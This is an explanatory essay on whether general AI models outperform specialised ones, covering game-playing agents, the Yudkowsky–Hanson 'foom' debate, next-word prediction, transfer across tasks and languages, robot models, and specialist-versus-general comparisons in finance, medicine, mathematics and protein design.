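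DreamerV3 used one configuration to learn over 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots. That count includes 20 robot tasks twice, once with camera images and once with direct measurements of the robot's body. DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised methods in nearly all of these domains and outperformed MuZero on Atari. One exception was a test that allows only two hours of play per game, where a more complicated method called EfficientZero still had the best score.

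The best-known result is from Minecraft, a game in which players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. Getting a diamond requires a sequence of 12 items and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first program to get one without human examples or a planned series of lessons. It found diamonds in every training run, each of which used one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier program, which learned from recordings of human players, needed 720 processors for nine days.

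Hafner and colleagues helped DreamerV3 by giving it ready-made actions for crafting items and making blocks break faster, because a program that is still acting partly at random will almost never hold down a button for hundreds of steps. They also chose how much to train per step of play separately for each benchmark, so the setup was not strictly a single configuration. DreamerV3 found diamonds during training, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that it succeeds only occasionally, and suggests that DreamerV3's memory may be too short for such long tasks.

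Its successor, Dreamer 4, uses human examples again. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it first imitates recorded play and then improves by practising inside its world model. It obtained an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of episodes and a diamond in 0.7%.

### A general method with narrow results

| System | What the researchers removed | What stayed built in | Tasks |
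| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (2015) | Hand-written evaluation | Rules, human games, some Go features | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, Go features, rollouts | Rules, board symmetry | 1 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetry, tuning for one game | Rules, encoding of each game | 3 |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, some settings for each type of game | 60 |
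| DreamerV3 (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025) | Most tuning for each domain | Rewards, available actions, amount of training | Over 150 |

Building in less knowledge does broadly make a method work on more tasks, but the effect depends on which knowledge is removed. Removing the records of human games made AlphaGo stronger without enabling it to play any other game, although it meant that nobody had to collect such records for the next game. Removing the assumption of symmetry and the simulator did more for breadth, because the assumption is false in chess and a simulator is often unavailable. The last column of the table exaggerates the growth in breadth, because it makes MuZero look twenty times as broad as AlphaZero by separately counting 57 Atari games that share the same screen and joystick.

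As with AlphaZero, the researchers trained a separate network for each game, so all of this breadth is in the methods rather than in any one network. Hafner and colleagues left training a single world model for many domains to future work. Even within one game, researchers later found that strong Go programs can lose to unusual strategies that a good amateur would easily beat, which suggests that superhuman skill may not extend far beyond the kinds of position that came up in training. According to a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Leela Zero, a public program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, fails in some positions to detect that a large group of stones is one move from capture, which is a possible cause of such losses.

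### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument about whether general AI would be simple. Since 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been debating "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that the rest of the world can't keep up. Hanson thought this unlikely, partly because he doubted that one project could build all the knowledge and components he believed broad ability needs. Yudkowsky thought a system's architecture, or basic design, mattered far more.

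In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new program supported his side. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, and it played better without it. If such knowledge was supposed to prevent sudden gains in ability, it had not done so here. DeepMind also had not needed to assemble components from a large market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI improving itself.

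He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. The need for a closed system is a serious limitation, since no program can run millions of companies or treat millions of patients to see what works. AlphaGo Zero also drew more on shared research than Yudkowsky's account suggests, because its type of network came from work on image recognition.

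Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks across a wide range of subjects. He thought AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but doubted that it was the last tool anyone would need, or close to it. In his experience of software, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the hard part is managing the complexity. One capable program that mostly used one tool was therefore weak evidence about what a broad system would require.

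This reply deals well with the number of tools, but less well with the point, raised by one of his readers, that AlphaGo Zero did better by replacing a complicated combination of parts with a simpler system, rather than just adding to a collection.

Hanson thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad, such as the human brain or, once they existed, similar artificial systems. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said he would move towards Yudkowsky's if AI systems kept gaining ability over a long period without becoming more complex. Yudkowsky thought Hanson now needed to assume that the real world contains vital facts that people took centuries to gather, and that an AI could not absorb them quickly through a good architecture, even though people learn them from one another. He proposed writing this assumption down and watching for signs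 that it was false.

Language models have since provided much of the missing evidence. They are far broader than AlphaGo Zero, and their core is a fairly simple network that repeats the same kind of layer many times. This counts against Hanson's expectation that breadth would need many different tools combined in intricate ways. One training run can also absorb a large part of what people have written, which undermines the assumption Yudkowsky attributed to him. Yudkowsky later commented that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed in order to generalise, and by how quickly they improved with more computation.

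But language models became broad by learning from human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without, and this fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. The harnesses, tools and specially prepared training data around today's models could also count as the kind of complexity he had in mind, though people added most of these to models that were already broad.

The evidence on computing power also favours Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions both men made between 2008 and 2013, finds that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, which Hanson had considered promising, but that Hanson did slightly better overall. Hanson had expected broad ability to come mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, and improvements to spread easily from one AI project to another. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and had guessed that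 a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate AlphaZero's training games. The four chips Yudkowsky stressed in his 2017 post on AlphaGo Zero were only what that program needed to play a game.

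## How does one trained model come to do many tasks?

DeepMind's game programs needed new training for every game, whereas a language model does many tasks with the same parameters. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar distinction between two ways of building AI that does many things. In the *task-based approach*, developers optimise a system for each task, much as engineers had to design separate ways of using electricity for light, heat and transport. In the *generalisation-based approach*, a system learns skills on some tasks and reuses them on others, with little or no training on the new ones. People do most of their work by generalising, since neither evolution nor childhood prepared them specifically for tasks such as filing tax returns.

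Ngo expected the task-based approach to make considerable progress where data is plentiful, as in driving, but he was sceptical of Eric Drexler's forecast that it would reach superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. He thought it would struggle, for example, with the job of a chief executive, who sets a company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, and how all of that will change over decades. Nobody can simulate so much of the world, and there have been far too few chief executives to supply the billions of training steps that reinforcement learning often needs. Ngo thought developers would instead train a system on other tasks with plenty of data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and that its planning and learning skills would carry over to the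 chief executive's job.

In Filan's 2022 podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo explained why narrow training doesn't produce such skills. A system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but it needs something better when it faces many different situations, has only a few examples to learn from, or has to act sensibly over weeks or months.

He considered the two approaches ends of a spectrum, partly because dividing work into tasks is arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then played other opponents, which could count as one task or two. The chief executive's job is also a less clear example now than it was in 2020. No company has millions of recorded careers to train on, but language models learn from the many shareholder letters, business memoirs and case studies on the web.

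### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in some text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ is the product of these predictions:

*p*(*s*₁) · *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) · … · *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the *loss*, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

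It is easy to see why a low loss takes more than a list of common phrases. Consider three unfinished sentences:

- "The keys to the cabinet …" continues with "are" far more often than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Predicting this takes some grammar.
- "The river that flows through Rome is the …" takes a fact.
- "Anna is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carl, so the youngest is …" takes a small piece of reasoning.

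In the last sentence, a model that has learned only that one of the three names comes next will give each name a probability of 1/3, for a loss of about 1.1. A model that works out the order and gives "Carl" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Training has no separate target for logic, but it tends to keep parameter changes that improve such predictions because they lower the loss.

The model might also find a shortcut, such as always choosing the name mentioned last. That works here but fails on "Carl is younger than Ben, and Ben is younger than Anna". The more varied the text, the more often shortcuts fail and the more a general method helps.

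Varied text also contains demonstrations of tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues found translations scattered through ordinary English web pages, such as a remark by someone who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". They describe a general system as one that predicts an output from both an input and a task, written *p*(output | input, task). They note that language can express all three in one sequence, such as a request for a translation followed by the English text and the French text. Supervised training would score only the model's predictions of the French text, while next-word training scores its predictions of the whole sequence. A model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would therefore also predict the translation as well as possible. This argument applies to an ideal model. In the team's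 preliminary experiments, real models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples.

### Instructions and examples

After this training, a model continues text, which isn't always what a user wants. If someone types "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with more quiz questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers fix this with *instruction tuning*. They collect instructions for many kinds of task, each with a good response, and train the model further to predict the responses. In 2021, Google researchers tested whether the effect carries over to new kinds of request by tuning a model on some types of language task and testing it on others. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt.

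A user can also define a task by giving examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, call this *in-context learning*. The examples go in the prompt (the text that the user supplies), and the model's parameters stay as they were. Here is a prompt for a task that probably nobody had set before:

- cat, Tuesday → kitten, Wednesday
- dog, Friday → puppy, Saturday
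- sheep, Sunday → lamb, Monday
- cow, Monday →

The right continuation is "calf, Tuesday". The first example fits many rules, including one in which the second item is always Wednesday. The second example excludes that rule, and the third confirms that the week starts again after Sunday. The model still only predicts the next token. The three examples make "calf" a much more probable continuation of the last line than it would be after "cow, Monday" alone, and "Tuesday" then becomes probable after "calf".

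The names of young animals, the order of the days, and lists that keep to a pattern are all common in ordinary text, and only their combination is new. It is therefore debatable whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it has already learned, and Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that covers both. Later researchers found that a model given such examples forms a compact internal representation of the task, a list of numbers they call a *function vector*. Extracting this vector and adding it to the model's internal activity on another prompt often makes the model do the task without examples.

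### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford and colleagues then tested it on tasks without training it for any of them. It scored 55 on answering questions about a passage, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems, which had learned from 127,000 examples of the task.

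Most of its other results were poor. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher on a measure of word overlap than three sentences picked at random. The summaries got much worse when the researchers left out the cue "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for a summary), so the cue was at least getting the model to attempt the right task. In translation from French, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Even that score was surprising, because the team had filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

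GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets, but these mainly measured how well it predicted text, the task it was trained on. Ngo therefore somewhat overstated its breadth in crediting it with state-of-the-art results on many other language tasks.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues gave it an instruction alone, one example, or as many examples as would fit in its context window, usually between 10 and 100.

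| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0%, a system trained for the task that also searched a text collection |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5%, a system of the same kind |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0%, earlier best |
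| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0, best trained system the team found |
| Analogies from a US college entrance test | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% | None |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | None |

The translation scores suggest that examples often show the model which task to do more than they teach it how. One pair of sentences raised the score by more than 12 points, but one pair is too little to teach French. The symbol puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt, because they are artificial and GPT-3 could rarely do them from an instruction alone. GPT-3 probably failed at reversed words partly because its tokens are chunks of words, so it never received the letters separately.

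GPT-3 also solved 80% of additions with three-digit numbers, but only about 10% with five-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. When GPT-3 got an addition wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, a mistake people make when calculating rather than reciting a memorised table. A later section discusses how far such breadth depends on similar material in the training text.

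### What do tasks share inside a model?

If a model learned each language or format separately, training on one would hardly help with the others. Researchers look for shared patterns in a model's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) summarises evidence that similar ideas produce similar activations in different languages, and that models use some of the same internal mechanisms for grammar across languages.

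*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) broke the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, into two million features and identified only 540 as specific to particular languages. That count depends on how strict the test is, and the remaining features are not necessarily all shared across languages. The features active in the most languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

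Some of the common structure seems to come from the subject matter. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared models trained on different languages with brain scans of people listening to the same story in English, Chinese or French. The models learned similar representations of meaning, and a mapping from model to brain fitted on speakers of one language also predicted brain activity in speakers of another.

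Languages have a lot in common, so Yuan and Su tried a harder comparison in *Beyond Language* (2026). They expressed 18 concepts, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from a model's activations in one form, then tested it on another. In the best of five models, the classifier was right 60% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

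However, the activations depended much more on the form than on the concept. Similarity between activations correlated at 0.43 to 0.53 with having the same form, and at only 0.10 to 0.20 with expressing the same concept. Yuan and Su also transplanted activations from the English version of a problem into the model's processing of another version. When the other version was in mathematical notation, 65–73% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, but when it was in code, only 16–22% did. They infer that the divide between describing something and giving a procedure for it is larger than the divide between words and symbols.

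By the same test, though, English was closer to mathematical notation than to Chinese. That is hard to believe if the test measures only meaning. It may partly reflect which tokens are likely to come next in each form. All five models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### When does training on more tasks help?

Training on one task can improve performance on another (*positive transfer*) or damage it (*negative transfer*). Suppose two robots have to grip a cup, and the best force is 10 newtons for one and 12 for the other. Human demonstrations scatter around the right force with a standard deviation of 4 newtons. Averaging *n* demonstrations from one robot gives an expected squared error of 16/*n*. Pooling *n* demonstrations from each robot doubles the data, but the average then centres on 11, which is off by 1 newton for both robots, so the expected squared error is 1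 + 8/*n*. Pooling therefore reduces the error when *n* is below 8 and increases it when *n* is above 8.

With 4 demonstrations per robot, pooling reduces the error from 4 to 3. With 100 it raises the error from 0.16 to 1.08. In general, if the best values are *a* and *b* and the standard deviation is σ, pooling helps when

(*a* − *b*)² < 2σ²/*n*,

that is, when the tasks are similar or data is scarce. A larger model has a third possibility, which is to share what the robots have in common and store the 2-newton difference separately. Transfer therefore depends on shared structure and on the model's *capacity*, roughly how much its parameters can store. It also depends on the mix of training data.

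*A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, DeepMind's early attempt at one network for very different tasks. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and robot movements into a single stream of tokens, and trained the network to imitate specialised systems by predicting the next action. On a scale where random actions score 0% and the specialised system for each task scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 simulated tasks.

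The researchers also kept four tasks out of the training data, then trained smaller versions of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. For a pole-balancing task, earlier training on all the data helped most. For a simulated assembly task that involved no images, earlier training on only text and pictures hurt performance. The same training helped in a three-dimensional maze game, whose scenes look fairly natural. In the Atari game Boxing, which looks like nothing else in the data, a network with no earlier training did better than any network that had it.

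Languages follow a similar pattern. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments. One of its measures compares a model trained on two languages in equal parts with a model trained on one. If the single-language model needs 42 billion tokens to reach a given loss and the bilingual model needs *t* billion, the score is (84 − *t*)/42. When *t* is 84, the bilingual model has also seen 42 billion tokens of the first language, so the second language made no difference and the score is zero. If the bilingual model needs only 63 billion tokens in total, the score is +0.5.

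Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so interference was common even between languages that look alike on the page. (Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others.)

**Capacity.** Gato reached average human scores on 23 Atari games, but a network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, did so on 44. This is the clearest sign that learning many tasks made Gato less skilled at some of them, although the other network also spent all its training on Atari, so limited capacity may not be the whole explanation. *RoboCat* (2023) reports that a small version of a later DeepMind robot model did badly on the harder simulated tasks when trained on all of them together.

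In multilingual models this problem is called the *curse of multilinguality*. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) found that adding languages to a model of fixed size at first helps languages with little training text, but eventually makes the model worse at every language. Enlarging the model allowed a version with 30 languages to match one with 7, but a version with 100 still did worse, partly because the languages had to share a fixed vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Longpre and colleagues confirmed that larger models lose less performance when languages are added.

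The loss may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 10 languages to 100 would roughly double the space needed. The proof doesn't cover everything a model has to learn about a language, and the paper still finds a loss in practice. The size of that loss depends on the data, the computation and the evaluation method.

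Training on several tasks usually minimises a weighted sum of their losses, *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + …, where each weight is a task's share of the data. If 99.9% of the text is English and 0.1% is Swahili, a small improvement in English counts about a thousand times as much as an equal improvement in Swahili. Developers can raise Swahili's share, but they soon have to repeat the same pages, and Longpre and colleagues found diminishing returns from repetition in Swahili and Hindi. Developers usually have to find a good mix of data by experiment. When Gato's developers taught a robot to stack a blue block on a green one, adding simulated demonstrations helped most when they made up 10% of the data.

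### Robots

Robots are a hard test of transfer because they differ in their cameras, joints and reach, and because each demonstration takes a person's time. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot. Its experiments used data from nine robot arms, and the results fit the cup example well. A network with 35 million parameters, trained on the pooled data, beat the original laboratories' methods on four of five small datasets. On one large dataset, however, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 92% for the same network trained on that dataset alone. A model with 55 billion parameters, also trained on the pooled data, scored 91%.

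The large model also transferred skills from one robot to another. Researchers tested a Google robot on skills that appeared only in another robot's data. Training on the pooled data raised its success rate from 27.3% to 75.8%; without the other robot's dataset, the rate was 42.8%. Starting from a model trained on web text and images also helped. A version with 5 billion parameters scored 44.4% when it started this way and 0% when it started from random parameters. Later robot models mostly start from such a model too, including the agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), which handles robots, video games and computer interfaces and comes close to or beats specialised systems.

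The range of robots and settings that one model can handle has kept growing. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes CrossFormer, a single network that controls 20 kinds of robot, including arms, four-legged robots and small drones, and performs as well as policies tailored to each. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), a 2025 model called π0.5 could handle objects in homes that were not in its training data.

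In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested the model of that name on folding T-shirts with a large industrial robot. All the laundry demonstrations had come from other robots, most of them smaller and lighter. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts, and ten expert operators, controlling that robot for this task for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of a smaller robot had tilted the gripper. π0.7 also matched specialised models at making espresso and folding boxes, without further training for each task.

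Part of the improvement came from labelling the data. When the team trained versions without labels on more laundry demonstrations, including slow and clumsy ones, performance could get worse because the model imitated good and bad folding alike. With labels for speed, quality and mistakes, the model kept improving as the data grew, and the team could ask it for fast, high-quality folding. Variety also mattered, since removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

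Models are still less reliable on new tasks than on tasks they have practiced. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. For a long unfamiliar job, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person first had to talk it through the steps. Ai and colleagues add that they can't be sure which tasks are new to the model because their dataset is so large.

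A robot model that generalises well may still need more work before it can run on a new robot. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) call this work the *embodiment gap* in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*. A language model has no equivalent problem with a new user's computer, because text has the same form everywhere.

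## Do general models beat specialised ones?

One general robot model can now match specialised ones at folding boxes, but Gato's weaker Atari scores suggest that a broader model can be less skilled at individual tasks. Results in other fields are also mixed, and depend heavily on which models the researchers compared. A specialist often beats a general model of similar size and age, but often loses to the best general model available, which is usually much larger and newer.

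### Finance

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT, a language model with about 50 billion parameters, on 569 billion tokens of financial and general text (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). The specialisation seems to have helped. On FiQA, a test of whether a text is positive or negative about a company, BloombergGPT scored 75, while BLOOM, a general model more than three times its size, scored 53.

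OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with small models each trained for one task. The first six rows of this table are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong labels, and the last two are percentages of right answers. GPT-4's figures are its best results, which usually came from prompts that included examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

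| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of news sentences | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment about a company (FiQA) | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sentiment of tweets about a share | 72 | Not tested | 72 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Relations between names in company filings | 47 | Not tested | 56 |
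| Calculations from financial reports | 78 | Not tested | 69 |
| The same, within a conversation | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they shared, without special training in finance. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may be the reason. The small specialised models did best at applying a fixed set of labels. GPT-4 did best at calculation, although human experts scored higher on one calculation test, with 91%.

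The specialist that scored 83 at finding names was a conditional random field, a fairly simple statistical model that labels each word in a sentence. It had trained on agreements much like those in the test. The same kind of model scored 17 when it trained on a general collection of text, while GPT-4 scored 36 with no examples. A specialist can therefore lose its lead when the documents differ from those it trained on.

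### Medicine

The cleanest way to measure the effect of specialisation is to compare a medical model with the general model it came from. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and gave each a win rate, roughly how often it outscores the other models. On questions with checkable answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B had a win rate of 0.46 and its medical version, MedGemma 27B, had 0.50. A smaller pair showed a similar gain. Medical training helped less reliably among the strongest models. Baichuan-M3 was slightly worse than its base model on checkable questions (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly better on open-ended ones (0.57 against 0.52).

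The leading general models still beat all of these, with win rates of 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro on checkable questions and 0.64 for GPT-5.2 on open-ended ones. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test designed to exclude questions that might have been in models' training data, GPT-5.2 also scored well above the best medical model, with 39.2%. MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google.

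*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that the models differ in scale and generation as well as in medical training, so such rankings don't show that medical training is useless. Warner and colleagues suspect that further medical training would improve even the best general models, though they haven't tested this.

Doctors mostly use finished products, and two studies from 2026 disagree about those. The first, by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialised clinical tools, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results:

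- On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the general models got 90.2–97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%.
- On 500 items from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians, the general models scored 77–88 out of 100, OpenEvidence 62.6 and UpToDate 61.3.
- On 100 real questions from physicians, which 12 clinicians graded without knowing the source of each answer, the general models again did better. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

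The second study found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. For each system, they subtracted the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness and the quality of its sources. Length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result, because it gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

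The source of the questions may matter most. The NYU team took its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, so each kind of system won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. This can't fully explain the results, since the studies also disagree about HealthBench. There, the NYU team had a panel of AI models grade the answers, while Feng and colleagues again used physicians.

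Both studies also have possible conflicts of interest. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competitor. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and its disclosures. OpenEvidence ran the survey for the second study and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

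OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose which models their tools use, so a "specialist" here could be a general model with medical sources and a carefully designed harness. The studies are therefore better evidence about products than about narrow and broad training. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence to look up things like drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases. None of these comparisons measured patients' health, so it is unclear whether either kind of tool improves it.

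### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some, whereas human contestants get nine hours for all six.

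A year later, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both were general language models, and they read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. However, DeepMind had given the Gemini model some specialised help: a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems.

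The seven extra points are a rough measure of progress because the problems change every year. Breadth increased much more than the score. AlphaGeometry 2 could not attempt a problem in number theory, while a general model can do both geometry and number theory and then explain its proof to a student. But specialised systems had not fallen behind on the score. Aristotle, a mathematical system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the 2025 problems, and it wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check them. Checkable proofs were an advantage of such systems, but general models have since learned to write Lean too.

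### Where specialists still lead

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain is still a job for specialised models. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaFold. Its second version, from 2020, takes in a protein's sequence and related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit the other. The network combines many such clues and outputs a 3D position for each atom. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured.

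Little of this knowledge exists as prose, and the output has to be numerically precise. Much the same is true of weather models, while chess engines also benefit from evaluating millions of positions a second. General language models could in principle learn these tasks, but training them to predict the next word of a text is an inefficient way to do it.

Specialised models can also still beat general ones when the task is simple and takes little compute. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested models at sorting patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories. MacBERT, with only 100 million parameters, did better than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model 70 times its size, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model. The comparison was uneven because only MacBERT had trained on the hospital's data, but a hospital with such data could realistically choose between a small model trained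 on it and a larger one used as is. The larger models had far more medical knowledge, but the task mostly required learning one hospital's administrative rules.

### Protein design with both kinds of model

Designing a protein reverses the prediction problem. The designer starts with a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that will produce it. OpenAI had earlier trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, for this work. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that the model learned from proteins together with information about their evolution and function. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can now design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code.

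The first laboratory experiment combined general and specialised models:

1. GPT-6.2 received the structure of a target protein and designed the shape of a small protein that might attach to it. In one case it first proposed a way the two proteins could interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow this.
2. Specialised models supplied amino-acid sequences for these shapes and chose which candidates to test.
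3. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the candidates. Of these, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding, with at least one success for each of the five targets.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Some of the targets were different, so the comparison is rough. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences, redesigning the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies). Of the 182 new versions, 70% bound to their target. This was an easier problem because the original nanobodies already worked.

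In computer tests, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts to build a protein around a given fragment, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. It correctly predicted how a small molecule sits in a protein about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. However, OpenAI acknowledges that memorised answers may have affected some of its benchmarks. OpenAI also lists predicting a whole structure from a sequence as a weakness.

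So a general model can now do a step that used to need a specialist, and does it better in some computer tests. The first experiment doesn't show how many of the 35 successes depended on the specialised models used alongside GPT-6.2. Finding out would require a second batch of designs in which GPT-6.2 also wrote the sequences and picked the candidates.

### When does a general model pay off?

Cost can matter as much as quality. Suppose that writing a system by hand takes 1,000 hours of work per task and training a separate model takes 200. A general model takes 100,000 hours to build once, plus 1 hour to set up for each task. These numbers are invented, and they assume that all three systems do the task equally well. For *n* tasks, the costs are 1,000*n*, 200*n* and 100,000 + *n* hours:

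| Number of tasks | Hand-written systems | Separately trained models | One general model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100,010 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,100 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 100,500 |
| 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 105,000 |

The general model becomes cheaper than hand-writing at about 100 tasks (100,000/999) and cheaper than separate training at about 500 (100,000/199). Better methods of training specialised models therefore make a general model harder to justify, unless they also make general models cheaper.

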